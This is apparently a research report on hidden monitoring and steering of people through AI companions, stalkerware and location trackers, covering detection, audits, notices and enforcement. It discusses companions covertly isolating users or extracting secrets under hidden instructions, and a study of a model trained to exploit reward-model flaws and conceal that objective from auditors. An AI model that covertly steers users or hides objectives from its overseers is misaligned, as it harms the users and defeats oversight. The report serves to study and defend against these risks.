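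If a companion's covert encouragement could not even get people to go for a walk, it would seem much less plausible that a companion could covertly isolate them. Success would be harder to interpret, because people may welcome a nudge towards something pleasant but resist one that would lose them a friend. Comparing new users with people who had talked to the same companion for a year would show whether attachment makes people easier to steer, which the short experiments could not.

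How well companions extract secrets needs to be tested separately. Researchers could give each participant an invented fact to keep from the companion, offer a small payment for keeping it, and count how many reveal it over several weeks to a companion with hidden instructions to find it out. The experiment would probably underestimate the risk, because an invented fact is easier to keep secret than a real plan to leave a husband, which a frightened person may badly want to talk about.

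## Whether users, specialists and auditors can detect hidden monitoring or steering

A woman who suspects that someone is reading her chats with an AI companion will probably check her phone for spyware. Phone scanners have become better at finding stalkerware, but they cannot inspect the operator's servers, which hold the chats and the companion's instructions. A specialist who goes through her accounts with her is more likely to discover that a partner has access. Hidden steering is harder to find, and if it targets only one user, an auditor would probably need the operator's records to detect it.

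### What phone scanners find

Chatterjee and colleagues (2018), in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, looked for the apps an abuser would find. They searched the web and app stores, then used machine learning to identify several hundred apps that could help someone spy on a partner. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use apps, such as family locators. The antivirus and anti-spyware tools the researchers tested failed to identify the dual-use apps as a threat. That failure is hard to fix, because a family locator's code doesn't show whether the person carrying the phone freely agreed to be tracked.

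People who install a scanner may not know about this limit. Fassl, Anell and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality*, analysed more than 500 reviews of two Android apps, Lookout Mobile Security and Anti Spy Mobile PRO, and reverse-engineered both apps. Some reviewers trusted an app because it had once caught something, sent regular reassuring notices, or gone years without an alert. "Haven't found anything yet but thats a good thing!!" wrote one, who felt much safer. The same app had found nothing for another reviewer, whose former partner was still reading their messages.

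Anti Spy Mobile mainly compared the internal name of each installed app with a list of 494 names, but a spyware maker can change an app's internal name. It also added up an app's permissions, such as access to location, microphone and text messages, and labelled the app suspicious if the total was high enough. When Fassl and colleagues tested the scanners on three spyware apps, Lookout recognised all three. Anti Spy Mobile recognised one and labelled the other two only suspicious, a label it also gave to Signal, a respected messaging app. The scanners gave different results for Find My Kids, which Lookout classified as safe and Anti Spy Mobile as spyware, and either could be right depending on whose phone the app is on.

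Detection of overt stalkerware has improved since then. For *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025), the testing company AV-Comparatives and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tried 13 Android security products on 17 stalkerware apps. The testers bought the most expensive version of each app and followed its maker's instructions, which often included turning off Google's built-in protection and hiding the app's icon.

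| Product | Stalkerware detected |
|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | 100% |
| Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky, McAfee | 94% |
| Avast, Avira, F-Secure | 88% |
| Norton, Sophos | 82% |
| G Data | 65% |
| Trend Micro | 59% |
| Google Play Protect | 53% |

EFF called this a marked improvement on a similar test in 2021. With only 17 apps, a single miss lowers a product's score by about six percentage points, so the small differences near the top mean little. Play Protect had the weakest result, which matters because it is the scanner that comes with the phone. The test covered commercial stalkerware but not ordinary family apps, the harder problem that Chatterjee and colleagues identified. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025) notes that there were slightly fewer distinct stalkerware products to test than in 2020 and 2021, and suggests that some people may have moved to Bluetooth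 trackers.

A correct alert can still put someone in danger. Most products recommended removing the stalkerware at once, and only Kaspersky warned that this might have consequences. Every product displayed its alert on the phone itself, where an abuser who receives screenshots could see it. AV-Comparatives recommends sending alerts through a separate channel, such as an email account the abuser cannot open, but no product offered this.

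### Going through devices and accounts with a specialist

In clinical computer security, a trained technologist examines a survivor's devices and accounts with her. Havron, Freed and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*, designed the procedure with advice from 56 professionals, including social workers, police officers and lawyers. After a caseworker refers the survivor, the technologist asks what worries her most, then uses a questionnaire to cover risks she may not have thought of, such as whether her children take their tablets on visits to their father. The technologist draws a map, called a technograph, of which people, devices and accounts are connected, then checks her account settings and connects her phone to ISDi, a scanner that lists apps that could be used for spying, including dual-use apps.

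*Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019) describes security checks with 31 survivors of abuse in New York City. Fifteen had noticed their devices behaving strangely, such as static or echoes during calls. The team found security problems for 14 of the 31, mostly by asking questions and looking at accounts. By asking one question about passwords, they learned that eight survivors used ones the abuser knew or could guess. Four survivors' accounts showed logins from devices that were unfamiliar or recognisably the abuser's. None of the survivors had known that Google, Facebook and Apple's iCloud list recent devices.

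The scanner contributed less. It flagged 60 apps, of which ten were false alarms and 50 were dual-use apps. The clients recognised and wanted 49 of the dual-use apps, which helps explain why antivirus companies are reluctant to flag such apps. A technologist, however, can ask the client whether she recognises and wants an app. The one exception could turn a phone into a remote surveillance camera, and it was bought while the client was living with her abuser.

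The larger group of 44 survivors that Havron and colleagues describe gave similar results. The consultations found problems for 23 of them:

- possible password compromise for 14
- unknown or unwanted devices with access to an account for 12
- a phone plan shared with the abuser or his family for four
- possible spyware for three
- a tablet with its built-in security restrictions removed for one.

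Some clients had more than one problem. The team seldom had proof that the abuser was using the weakness it had found. The team suggests spyware was rare partly because many abusers could see what they wanted through accounts, and because nearly all the clients had moved out and many had reset or replaced their devices. Spyware might be more common among people who still live with an abuser, but the study included very few of them.

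An abuser who suddenly loses access may become violent, so before fixing a problem, the technologists discussed with the client, and with her caseworker if possible, what he would notice, what he would lose and how he might react. They said "you could change your password" instead of "you should". Some clients decided to leave things as they were for the time being. Others didn't want to wait, including one who said she would call the police if he reacted badly.

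It is uncertain how much clinics improve survivors' lives. Havron and colleagues had heard of no retaliation resulting from a consultation, and the 19 clients for whom they found no problem were mostly relieved. But they didn't measure whether abusers' access to accounts fell afterwards. Clients' relief also doesn't show that they were safe, because a consultation can miss problems, and the team never found an explanation for two clients' concerns.

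The time each consultation takes limits how many people clinics can help. In New York, each one took two or three researchers between half an hour and two hours, and arranging appointments took many more hours every week. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) adds that specialists are expensive to train, that people in rural areas live far from clinics, and that a consultation depends on what a frightened person can remember and feels able to say. *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions*, based partly on interviews with consultants from three clinics, found that traumatic stress can disrupt a session. Most survivors never reach a clinic. In *I really just leaned on my community for support*, Gupta, Walsh and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine survivors who had mostly turned to friends, relatives and others around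 them, who sometimes didn't believe them or gave advice that didn't work.

The questionnaire and the map would work for AI companions with little change. A technologist could ask who chose the companion, whose email address it is registered to, who pays for it and who else has used it. For the woman whose partner set up her companion on his own account, the answers would reveal most of his power over it before anyone looked at a phone.

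### Advice from language models

A survivor who cannot reach a clinic may ask a chatbot. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots made for people facing partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee, on survivors' questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora. Experts checked 268 answers against guidance from support organisations and product makers, and found fault with 86%. The share they rated unsafe was lowest for GPT-4o, at 54%, and highest for Aimee, at 74%. The most common reason was that the answer lacked a warning.

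Many of the errors came from giving ordinary security advice to someone whose adversary lives with her. The chatbots suggested securing the home wifi 19 times when the abuser shared the home or had already installed spyware. They recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, 21 times for problems it could not solve. They failed 80 times to warn that a change might provoke the abuser. In ten answers they described static on calls, odd texts or pop-ups as signs of spyware, though the research team's technologists had not found these to be reliable signs. Static is one of the things that brought people to the New York clinic, so a chatbot may confirm a user's mistaken suspicion of spyware when the abuser is simply logging in to the user's accounts.

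The researchers also asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel following such answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident, and they rated the answers that experts considered perfect no higher than the flawed ones. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference, but it provides no evidence that survivors can tell good advice from bad. Some questions came from people who appeared to want to spy on a partner, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two-thirds of these.

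*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in September 2025 with 50 questions from a Reddit forum on stalking. The questions went to five chatbots: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the support chatbots Ruth and HopeChat. Of the 250 answers, 16.8% covered everything in the experts' reference answer, and 19.6% contained advice that could increase the danger or destroy evidence. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth, for example, suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages. Asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude raised the possibility of a mental-health condition before it addressed the worry, which could harm a woman whose partner keeps telling her she imagines things.

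Google results and Reddit threads were not clearly safer. Damaging guidance appeared in 17.3% of relevant web pages from Google and 13.3% of relevant Reddit threads, though the researchers assessed only 30 threads. The 19.6% figure is not evidence that models improved after GPT-4o, because Tabassum and colleagues counted harmful recommendations, while Prakash and colleagues also counted missing warnings. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, and both asked a single question without follow-up, whereas a good adviser would ask whether the abuser lives in the house.

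Neither study asked about AI companions. A woman might well ask the companion itself whether someone is using it to monitor or steer her, but this would be a mistake if someone else has access to it. That person could read her question, and the companion's answer would be a guess because it normally has no record of who has logged in. If that person had also edited its instructions, they might have told it what to say.

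### Why a phone scan cannot settle the matter

A scanner examines the software on a phone, so it finds nothing when a partner reads the chats through the ordinary companion app, or when the operator changes the system prompt on its own servers. Someone who monitored the phone's internet traffic would see the phone exchanging encrypted data with the operator, as it normally does.

The table sets out what could reveal each kind of hidden access or influence. It is an inference from how companion services usually work.

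| What is happening | What could reveal it | Whose help the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A partner reads the chats on his own phone | A list of signed-in devices or past logins | The operator's, if the app has no such list |
| A partner reads them on the user's phone | Records of when the app was open, which are weak evidence | Usually nobody's |
| A partner edits the character or memory | An edit history with times and devices | The operator's |
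| An employee reads the chats | An access log that employees cannot alter | The operator's |
| The operator steers all users, or a large group | Test accounts, or the system prompt | Nobody's for test accounts |
| The operator steers one user | The full text the model received in her conversations | The operator's and the user's |
| Someone has trained a hidden objective into the model | Extensive testing, or study of the model and its training data | The model supplier's, except for testing |

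### Test accounts and comparisons

An auditor can learn a good deal about a companion without the operator's permission. De Freitas and colleagues sent goodbyes to popular apps and found replies that tried to keep the user from leaving. A goodbye is enough to trigger such replies, but detecting slow steering would require test users maintained for weeks. Each would have an invented job, sister and partner, and a script would mention the sister and partner at set intervals. The auditor would count how often the companion criticised the sister, discouraged a visit or asked about the test user's plans.

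The number of replies an auditor needs to detect a behaviour depends on how rare it is. If it appears in a share *p* of relevant replies, and replies are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a remark that appears once in 200 relevant replies, an auditor needs about 600 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor who sent nine messages, as Brigham and colleagues did for other purposes, would almost certainly miss it.

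One unkind remark about a user's sister is weak evidence of steering, because language models produce odd replies at random. The auditor has to show that such remarks are more frequent than they would be without steering. Suppose an unmodified companion criticises the sister in 1% of relevant replies and a steered one in 2%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the auditor would need about 2,300 replies from each. At ten relevant replies a day per account, 23 test accounts for each companion would produce that many in ten days. In practice the auditor would need more replies, since those within one account resemble each other. Software could run such an audit cheaply, but finding an unmodified companion for comparison would be harder.

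Auditors can look for hidden steering by comparing test accounts. They give every test user the same script but vary one fact, such as age, sex, loneliness or whether the person has tried to cancel a subscription. If companions discourage lonely users more often than others from seeing friends, the service is treating them differently. The cause could be a deliberate rule or a pattern the model learned in training, and the test cannot show which.

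Test accounts cannot detect steering aimed at one person. If an operator alters the companion of a woman he knows, or a husband edits his wife's, the test accounts are unaffected. A dishonest company could also learn to recognise test users by their scripted lives and give them a companion that does not monitor or steer them. An advocate could open a new account with the same published character and compare its replies with those the woman receives, but her companion's months of stored memories would make the replies differ even without steering.

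### Reading the prompts and logs

Some of these questions are easy to answer if the operator cooperates. Anyone who had read the system prompts in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues would have quickly known which chatbots were collecting personal details.

The auditor would need the text the model received, not just the template the company says it uses. Even if the template is clean, someone could make one user's companion hostile by changing its character description or stored memories. A sound inspection would therefore take a random sample of real conversations, with the users' consent, and compare the complete text the model received before each reply with the approved version. If a user suspects that she is a target, the auditor would check her conversations.

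Access logs show who opened a conversation and when. They could expose an employee who keeps returning to one woman's chats, but they are less useful against a partner who shares her login. His device and internet address may differ from hers, but if he reads the chats on her phone while she is asleep, the log shows her phone on her home wifi. She might be able to say she was asleep at the time, but that would help only if someone believed her.

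The reliability of an access log also depends on who keeps it. The founder of Seewa AI, a companion site, told a reporter that he reads users' chats, and he would be the one keeping the log of his own access. A log protects users from the person who runs the servers only if another organisation holds a copy that person cannot change. Inspection lets one more stranger read intimate conversations, and an operator can refuse it unless the law gives someone the power to require it.

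### Finding an objective hidden in the model

An operator could also train a hidden objective into the model, so that even an accurate copy of the system prompt would contain nothing suspicious. A supplier could do this without the operator's knowledge, but a partner with a login could not.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. They trained a model at Anthropic to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even where flaws in those programs favoured worse answers. The model did not reveal this objective when asked. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the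 model messages and read its replies, failed.

That is the closest available comparison of auditing with and without internal access, but it involved only four teams and one model. The training data included documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit, which gave the successful teams something to search for. A company that wanted to hide an objective would be unlikely to hand over such documents.

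Automated auditors have done less well. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave an AI agent the same task, with tools for examining the model's internals. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. When another agent combined the results of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not admit to when asked. The most useful tools helped the auditing agent send the model widely varied prompts, which suggests that success does not always depend on internal access. Patient outsiders may therefore find some hidden behaviour in companions too.

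All of these auditors knew there was something to find, an advantage that a companion's auditor would lack. If an audit of a real companion finds nothing, the companion may have no hidden monitoring or steering, or the audit may be too weak to detect it. To tell which, the auditors could have a colleague secretly alter some test companions before the audit, so that one criticises the user's sister once a week and another asks about travel plans, and then count how many the team catches. A team that catches four in ten should report that rate alongside any finding that it saw no steering.

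## Whether notices, consent screens and app-store rules stop covert monitoring

A phone scanner cannot detect a partner reading a woman's chats through the ordinary companion app, but the service could notify her. App stores often rely on disclosure too, allowing monitoring on condition that it is not secret. Research on phone apps and location trackers supports this approach up to a point. A notice can help if it reaches the person being monitored, the abuser cannot hide it, and she is free to act on it. Existing notices often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

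### Notices to the buyer, the public and the person monitored

Buyers are usually notified in the terms of service, which Hutchings thinks are meant more to limit the company's liability than to prevent misuse. A warning might deter someone who had never considered the law, but it is unlikely to deter an abusive husband who is knowingly monitoring his wife.

Public notices, such as privacy policies and store labels, let researchers and journalists compare a company's promises with its conduct. Through such a comparison, Brigham and colleagues found apps that asked about users' sexual interests without reporting it on their labels. These notices are of little use to a woman whose partner chose the app, since she may never have seen its store page.

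Only a notice to the person being monitored can end the secrecy, but that notice is the hardest to deliver. The company may not know she exists, and even if it does, it can reach her only through a phone or account that someone else may control.

### Consent when someone else holds the phone

A consent screen records that someone tapped "allow", but not who did. With stalkerware, it is normally the abuser, who needs physical access to the victim's phone to install the app. Since Android 12, users have been able to give an app their approximate location when it asks for the precise one, but the person installing a monitoring app makes that choice, not the person being tracked. *Catch Me If You Scan* (Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings, 2025) describes how two of these apps handled the option. mLite did not work if the installer chose approximate location, and TheTruthSpy kept sending the installer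 back to the phone's settings until they allowed precise location.

Sending the consent request to the victim's own email address would stop the abuser from answering it himself, but he could still tell her what to answer. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2025), a draft analysis of stalking with location trackers, includes a composite case based on reports from the field. In it, Lemon insists on access to Lime's phone, supposedly to check it for dangerous apps. Lemon also hits Lime and threatens to tell Lime's conservative parents that Lime is gay. Someone in Lime's position might agree to any request on the screen, and the company would then hold a record of consent.

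Such a record can even prevent a warning. Some services let a family share one tracker so that it does not set off alerts on relatives' phones. Delano and colleagues point out that an abuser could add the victim to the group to suppress those alerts.

### What Google's rules changed

Google has twice tightened the rules of Google Play, its Android app store, in ways that affect stalkerware. In October 2018 it ruled that only apps that needed text messages and call logs for their main purpose could access them, and gave developers until 9 January 2019 to comply. In October 2020 it banned stalkerware. Monitoring apps for parents and employers were still allowed, but ITPro's *Google bans ‘stalkerware’ from Play store* reports that they had to show a persistent notification and a unique icon, and could not advertise themselves as spying tools.

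Developers must also mark these apps as monitoring tools in their code, according to Google's *Use of the isMonitoringTool Flag*. Google Play Protect then warns the phone's user that a monitoring app is present.

Privacy International's *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification* criticised the 2020 rule before it took effect. The rule barred apps from tracking a spouse "without their knowledge or permission unless a persistent notification is displayed". Read literally, this wording meant a notification could replace permission, although another clause limited such apps to parents and employers. Privacy International also warned that whoever installs the app can usually hide its notification in the phone's settings.

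Vijay and colleagues traced how developers responded to both rules. They analysed 82 versions of apps from four stalkerware families, released between 2012 and 2025. Of these, 75 were official versions and seven were copies from unofficial markets, some of them altered. The team examined each app's code to see what it could do, and ran apps on test phones to see how they behaved.

| Family | Official versions analysed | Where people could get it | How the developer responded |
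|---|---|---|---|
| Cerberus | 21 | Google Play until 2019 and again from 2023; the developer's website | Put a reduced version in the store and kept fuller ones on the website |
| TrackView | 22 | Google Play; since late 2021, partly the developer's website | Split the product into separate apps |
| mLite and mSpy | 22 | mLite on Google Play; mSpy on the developer's website | Made mLite comply, late; ignored the rules for mSpy |
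| TheTruthSpy | 10 | Outside Google Play only | Ignored the rules and renamed the app PhoneParental |

Developers who distributed apps outside the official app store had little reason to obey its rules, and TheTruthSpy, mSpy and the website versions of Cerberus ignored them. People install these apps by sideloading, which means getting them from outside the official store. Some of Android's newer privacy protections apply only to apps that developers declare as built for newer versions of the system, so developers outside the store often kept building for older versions.

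Developers who wanted to stay in the store complied slowly. mLite kept its access to texts and call logs until December 2019, eleven months after the deadline, and its developer did not mark it as a monitoring tool until June 2023. No recent store version of Cerberus or TrackView was marked as one.

Since version 8, released in 2017, Android has required apps to display a notification during certain continuing activities, such as using the camera or microphone. Some monitoring apps displayed one that gave the victim almost no information. A May 2025 version of mSpy titled its notification "Foreground Service", which looks like a routine message from the phone. From May 2018, mLite's notification had a transparent icon, which made it invisible in the status bar.

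TrackView's developer moved the prohibited functions to an app for the target's phone, available from the developer's website. After the full app left Google Play in late 2021, the store offered only a viewer for the person doing the monitoring. The viewer contained links to the website app, although Google's rules forbid such links. Cerberus's developer similarly split one function between two versions. The store version can photograph someone who fails to unlock the phone, while the website version can secretly take a photo on a remote command.

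Vijay and colleagues conclude that the rules mostly displaced abusive functions instead of eliminating them. The evidence is good for these four families. But the researchers chose recently active families, so the sample would exclude developers who gave up because of the rules. They also did not count the products' users. Sideloading takes extra steps, which may deter some abusers who rely on ordinary user interfaces, though nobody appears to have measured how many. The security company Avast reported a 239% rise in encounters with stalkerware from 2020 to 2023, but better detection could explain part of the rise.

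Google Play also openly offers many dual-use apps, which have a legitimate purpose but can be used to monitor a partner. For *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022) searched the store in 15 languages for 47 days between April and June 2020, using phrases such as "track wife's location". They collected 51,868 apps and estimated that 3,988 were dual-use, extrapolating from samples in which they identified 854 such apps by hand. However, the inputs they report (8,226 likely candidates, 41.7% of them dual-use) give about 3,430. Only three of the apps they identified were explicitly advertised for spying on a partner, so a ban on such advertising would not affect the others.

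It is hard to tell how much Google's rules reduced the number of dual-use apps in its store. By 2020, 83% of the 2,473 that researchers had found in 2018 were gone. Almansoori and colleagues suspect that the 2020 ban was the reason, but their main search ended before it took effect. A repeat search in 2022 produced an estimate of 2,025 dual-use apps, but it lasted only one day. Google also blocked some searches about tracking a partner, but in nine of the 15 languages it blocked none of the researchers' initial searches. In Spanish, it suggested "rastrear a tu esposo" ("track your husband").

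Vijay and colleagues want Android itself to show the phone's user repeated warnings that nobody can dismiss when an app behaves suspiciously, for instance by hiding its icon while collecting location data. Privacy International made a similar proposal in 2020. Such warnings would cover sideloaded apps and would not depend on developers to report on themselves. Apple and Google already provide similar warnings about location trackers.

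### Alerts about unwanted location trackers

An AirTag, Apple's tracker for lost belongings, sends out a Bluetooth signal. Strangers' phones that detect the signal report its location, which the AirTag's owner can see on a map. Someone can also hide an AirTag in a partner's car. The partner has not installed or agreed to anything, so an alert may be her only warning.

Early protections left much of the work to victims. According to Tom's Guide's *AirTag anti-stalking measures tested*, an AirTag away from its owner took three days to make a sound, a delay Apple chose to balance protection against excessive alarms. Apple released an app called Tracker Detect for Android users, but Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022), in *AirGuard*, found it unconvincing and built their own. Hutchings recalls that victims had to know which type of tracker someone might be using, download the matching app and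 often scan repeatedly by hand in different places. Turk and Hutchings (2024), in *Stop Following Me!*, found problems with the availability, usability and effectiveness of such features, and concluded that the features did not appear sufficient to prevent many cases of stalking.

Automatic alerts can reach people who don't suspect they are being tracked. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Apple and Google, sets out how these alerts should work across brands. A compatible tracker broadcasts a signal that phones can recognise, and a phone alerts its user when an unknown tracker seems to be travelling with her. While near its owner, the tracker changes its Bluetooth address every 15 minutes to stop strangers from following the owner. Once separated from the owner, it keeps the same address for 24 hours so that other phones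 can recognise it.

Phones suppress alerts while the owner is nearby, because otherwise anyone sharing a car with a friend who had tagged keys might get one. The tracker switches to separated mode after more than 30 minutes away from the owner. Ledvina and colleagues worry that false alerts would frighten people or teach them to ignore real ones. But the exception helps an abuser who lives with the victim, since the tracker will be near him much of the time. Delano and colleagues add that an abuser who has the login for the victim's own tracker can use it to follow her without triggering an alert, because the system treats the tracker as hers.

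Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues (2025), in *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, tested the alerts on people who were not expecting them. They gave participants a disguised AirTag to carry, telling them the study was about activity tracking, and most received an alert within 24 hours. That is far better than scanning by hand, but a day can be too long. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) found that AirTags and SmartTags, a rival product, could locate half of a person's movements to within ten metres with a delay of an hour, so an abuser may already know where a victim's shelter is by the time the alert arrives.

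Altered trackers can also delay or prevent an alert. Phones have to recognise the same tracker over time, and *AirCatch* (2026) explains why one that keeps changing its identity should be harder to detect. Silencing a tracker removes another warning. Six Colors' *Silencing AirTags enables stalkers and domestic violence* (2026) urged ElevationLab to recall an accessory that silenced AirTags, and the company withdrew it two weeks later, as Mendes (2026) reported in *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns*.

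Two recent lawsuits against Apple allege failures in AirTag tracking alerts on ordinary phones. AppleInsider's *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple* (2026) reports an Oregon woman's claim that she never received a warning. AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) describes a suit alleging that someone with the iPhone's passcode can turn off the alerts. If that is correct, a partner who knows the passcode can disable the alert meant to expose him.

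There was still no finished standard for detecting unwanted location trackers in early 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, had planned to have one ready to publish by July 2025, according to the working group's charter in *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*. The IETF's list of the group's documents shows the threat model as an active draft, dated 26 February 2026, and both drafts of the technical rules as expired. Apple and Google's specification, which they revised in June, is also a draft.

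### What a companion notice would have to say

Unlike a tracker alert, a label stating that a companion is an AI does not warn the user that someone may be monitoring her. Some laws require such labels, and they may help a user who thinks she is talking to a human, at least until they scroll out of view. But they do not tell her who can read the chat or rewrite the character. They could even encourage her to confide, if she takes "this is an AI" to mean that no person will see what she types.

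For trackers, Delano and colleagues propose a more useful log that the tracker's owner cannot easily delete, with entries such as "User B viewed the location of Device X at [time]". They exclude cloud accounts from their threat model, so applying the idea to AI companions is an inference. The table lists proposed disclosures that a companion service could make. The service's designers would need to test the wording and timing with users and survivors.

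| What the user needs to know | What the notice would state | When she would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read this chat | Devices signed in to the account; whether the operator's staff or the model supplier can read chats, and why | Before the first conversation, then every month or so |
| Who has opened it | The device or staff role, and the time | In a log; also in the chat if the device is new |
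| Who changed the companion | What changed in the character or persistent memory, from which device, and when | Before the next reply |
| Whether the operator changed it | The change to the system prompt or model, in plain words | Before the next conversation |
| Whether the record is changing hands | The new holder, and the last date for deleting chats | Well before the transfer |

The notice should go to the person who talks to the companion, but with a shared login the service has only one customer on record. Emails would go to the account administrator, who may be the partner reading her chats. A message inside the chat is more likely to reach her because she sees it when she uses the companion. It should stay there for several days even if someone tries to dismiss it, since her partner could open the app first. He can still see the message, so any sign-in log it includes should leave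 out locations, which he could use to find out where she was when she signed in.

How often an app should send notices depends on the event. A user who gets a notice every time she opens the app on her own tablet will soon stop reading notices. An occasional reminder is enough for access that has not changed. If someone else has rewritten the companion's instructions, the app should tell her before she takes its advice, for example about her sister.

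Even a well-designed notice would miss some monitoring. If a partner reads a woman's chats on her unlocked phone, the log shows only access from her own phone. Notices also offer less protection against the operator, because the operator writes them. Seewa AI promised its users encryption while its founder read their conversations, and a company that secretly steered one user would be unlikely to tell her. But a specific statement, such as "no employee opened your chats in May", would at least give an auditor a claim to check against the company's records.

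### When a warning provokes the abuser

Disclosure can turn secret monitoring into open monitoring without ending it. A man who learns that the app notifies his partner when he signs in may stop signing in and demand to see her chats every evening instead. She would at least know to be careful about what she tells the companion, but she would have lost a private place to talk.

A victim may also be unable to act on a warning. In another composite case from Delano and colleagues, Strawberry gets an alert about a tracker, probably in the car, but can't find it. Strawberry's partner controls the money and would know about a visit to a mechanic. Privacy International points out that deleting a monitoring app, or even using the phone differently, could have consequences for the victim. Hutchings warns that an abuser who discovers that a survivor is seeking help may see it as a challenge to his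 control and become violent. In earlier research, Hutchings found that many "quick exit" buttons, which are meant to help survivors hide their visits to support websites, would let an abuser easily discover which site they had visited.

A companion notice should therefore avoid advising the user to remove a device or change her password at once. It could include a warning that another person may notice these changes, a reminder that she may want to save evidence first, and directions for reaching a domestic abuse service from a safer device. The chat message could be neutral, such as "This companion's instructions changed on Tuesday". This might reduce the risk, though a man who had changed the instructions would still realise that she knew.

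In the case of Lime and Lemon, an alert on Lime's phone would be dangerous, so Delano and colleagues suggest letting someone in Lime's position view a log of recent alerts from another phone or a computer. A companion service could offer the same, provided that viewing the log left no trace for the other person to find. This would help a woman who already suspects her partner and can borrow a friend's laptop. If she didn't suspect him, she would have no reason to check the log, so only a message in the chat could warn her, and her partner might read it too.

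## What bans, fines and companion laws have achieved

A user who is notified of monitoring still has to deal with whoever is doing it, whereas authorities can use the law to act against that person or company directly. In the United States, regulators and prosecutors have punished a few stalkerware vendors, but the trade has not visibly shrunk. Coercive control offences cover partners and sometimes relatives, but not companies. Laws on AI companions mostly regulate companies and contain few provisions on secret access to chats.

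### Stalkerware cases in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled its first stalkerware case in 2019. Retina-X Studios had sold more than 15,000 subscriptions to three apps, MobileSpy, PhoneSheriff and TeenShield, supposedly for monitoring children and employees. The FTC alleged that the company told purchasers how to hide the apps' icons and took no steps to check whom they were monitoring. A hacker had broken into the company's cloud storage twice, although the company had told customers in its policies that "Your private information is safe with us."

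Under the settlement, Retina-X and its owner, James Johns, had to delete the data their apps had collected. They could still sell monitoring apps if purchasers stated that they would monitor only a child, an employee or an adult who had consented in writing. The phone also had to show an icon with the app's name, which only a parent monitoring a minor could remove. The icon might alert a victim, but an abusive husband could lie in the purchaser's statement. The FTC's announcement mentions no duty to tell the people customers had already monitored.

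In the second case, the FTC (2021) announced in September 2021 that it had banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. SpyFone's apps appeared as "System Service" in the phone's settings and let the purchaser send texts that seemed to come from the victim. In August 2018, an intruder obtained data on about 2,200 people, including photos, audio recordings and locations. Zuckerman told purchasers that he had brought in security firms and would work with the police, but he did neither.

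SpyFone also had to delete the data it had collected illegally and notify the owners of the monitored devices. The Record's *The FTC wants to ban a stalkerware app maker* asked at the time whether such measures were enough. It is unclear how many owners received a notice. The FTC reviewed Zuckerman's compliance at length in December 2025 but did not mention whether the notices went out.

That review followed Zuckerman's request to lift or loosen the order, which also covers data security at his other businesses. He said complying cost him more than $100,000 a year. The FTC refused and found he had broken the order in three of the previous four years. The order required independent security assessments, but the first assessor had accepted statements about the security programme without checking the evidence for them. FTC staff rejected that assessment in March 2023, and a second assessor did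 not judge the improved programme adequate until February 2024. An audit duty for companion operators could fail in the same way if nobody checks the auditor's work.

People behind SpyFone may have returned under another name. EPIC (2025), a privacy research group that joined five other organisations in opposing Zuckerman's request, cites a TechCrunch report linking SpyFone developers to a later monitoring product called SpyTrac. The report's evidence includes LinkedIn profiles and work portfolios. The FTC's 2025 decision does not mention SpyTrac, so the connection remains a press allegation. The developer of TheTruthSpy did rename its app PhoneParental, but no FTC ban prompted that change.

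According to EPIC's letter, New York's attorney general obtained $410,000 in 2023 from companies that had illegally promoted spyware. In January 2026, Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty to a federal crime that covers making and advertising devices for secretly intercepting communications. His company had marketed its product for spying on spouses. The Record's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports that the judge fined him $5,000 and imposed no prison time beyond the one day he had already served. Many stalkerware vendors charge up to $100 a month, so 50 customers at that price would cover the fine in a month.

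Hackers may have done as much as the authorities to shut these products down. pcTattletale went out of business after a data breach, before its founder was convicted. Retina-X stopped selling its apps in 2018, after it was first hacked and before the settlement.

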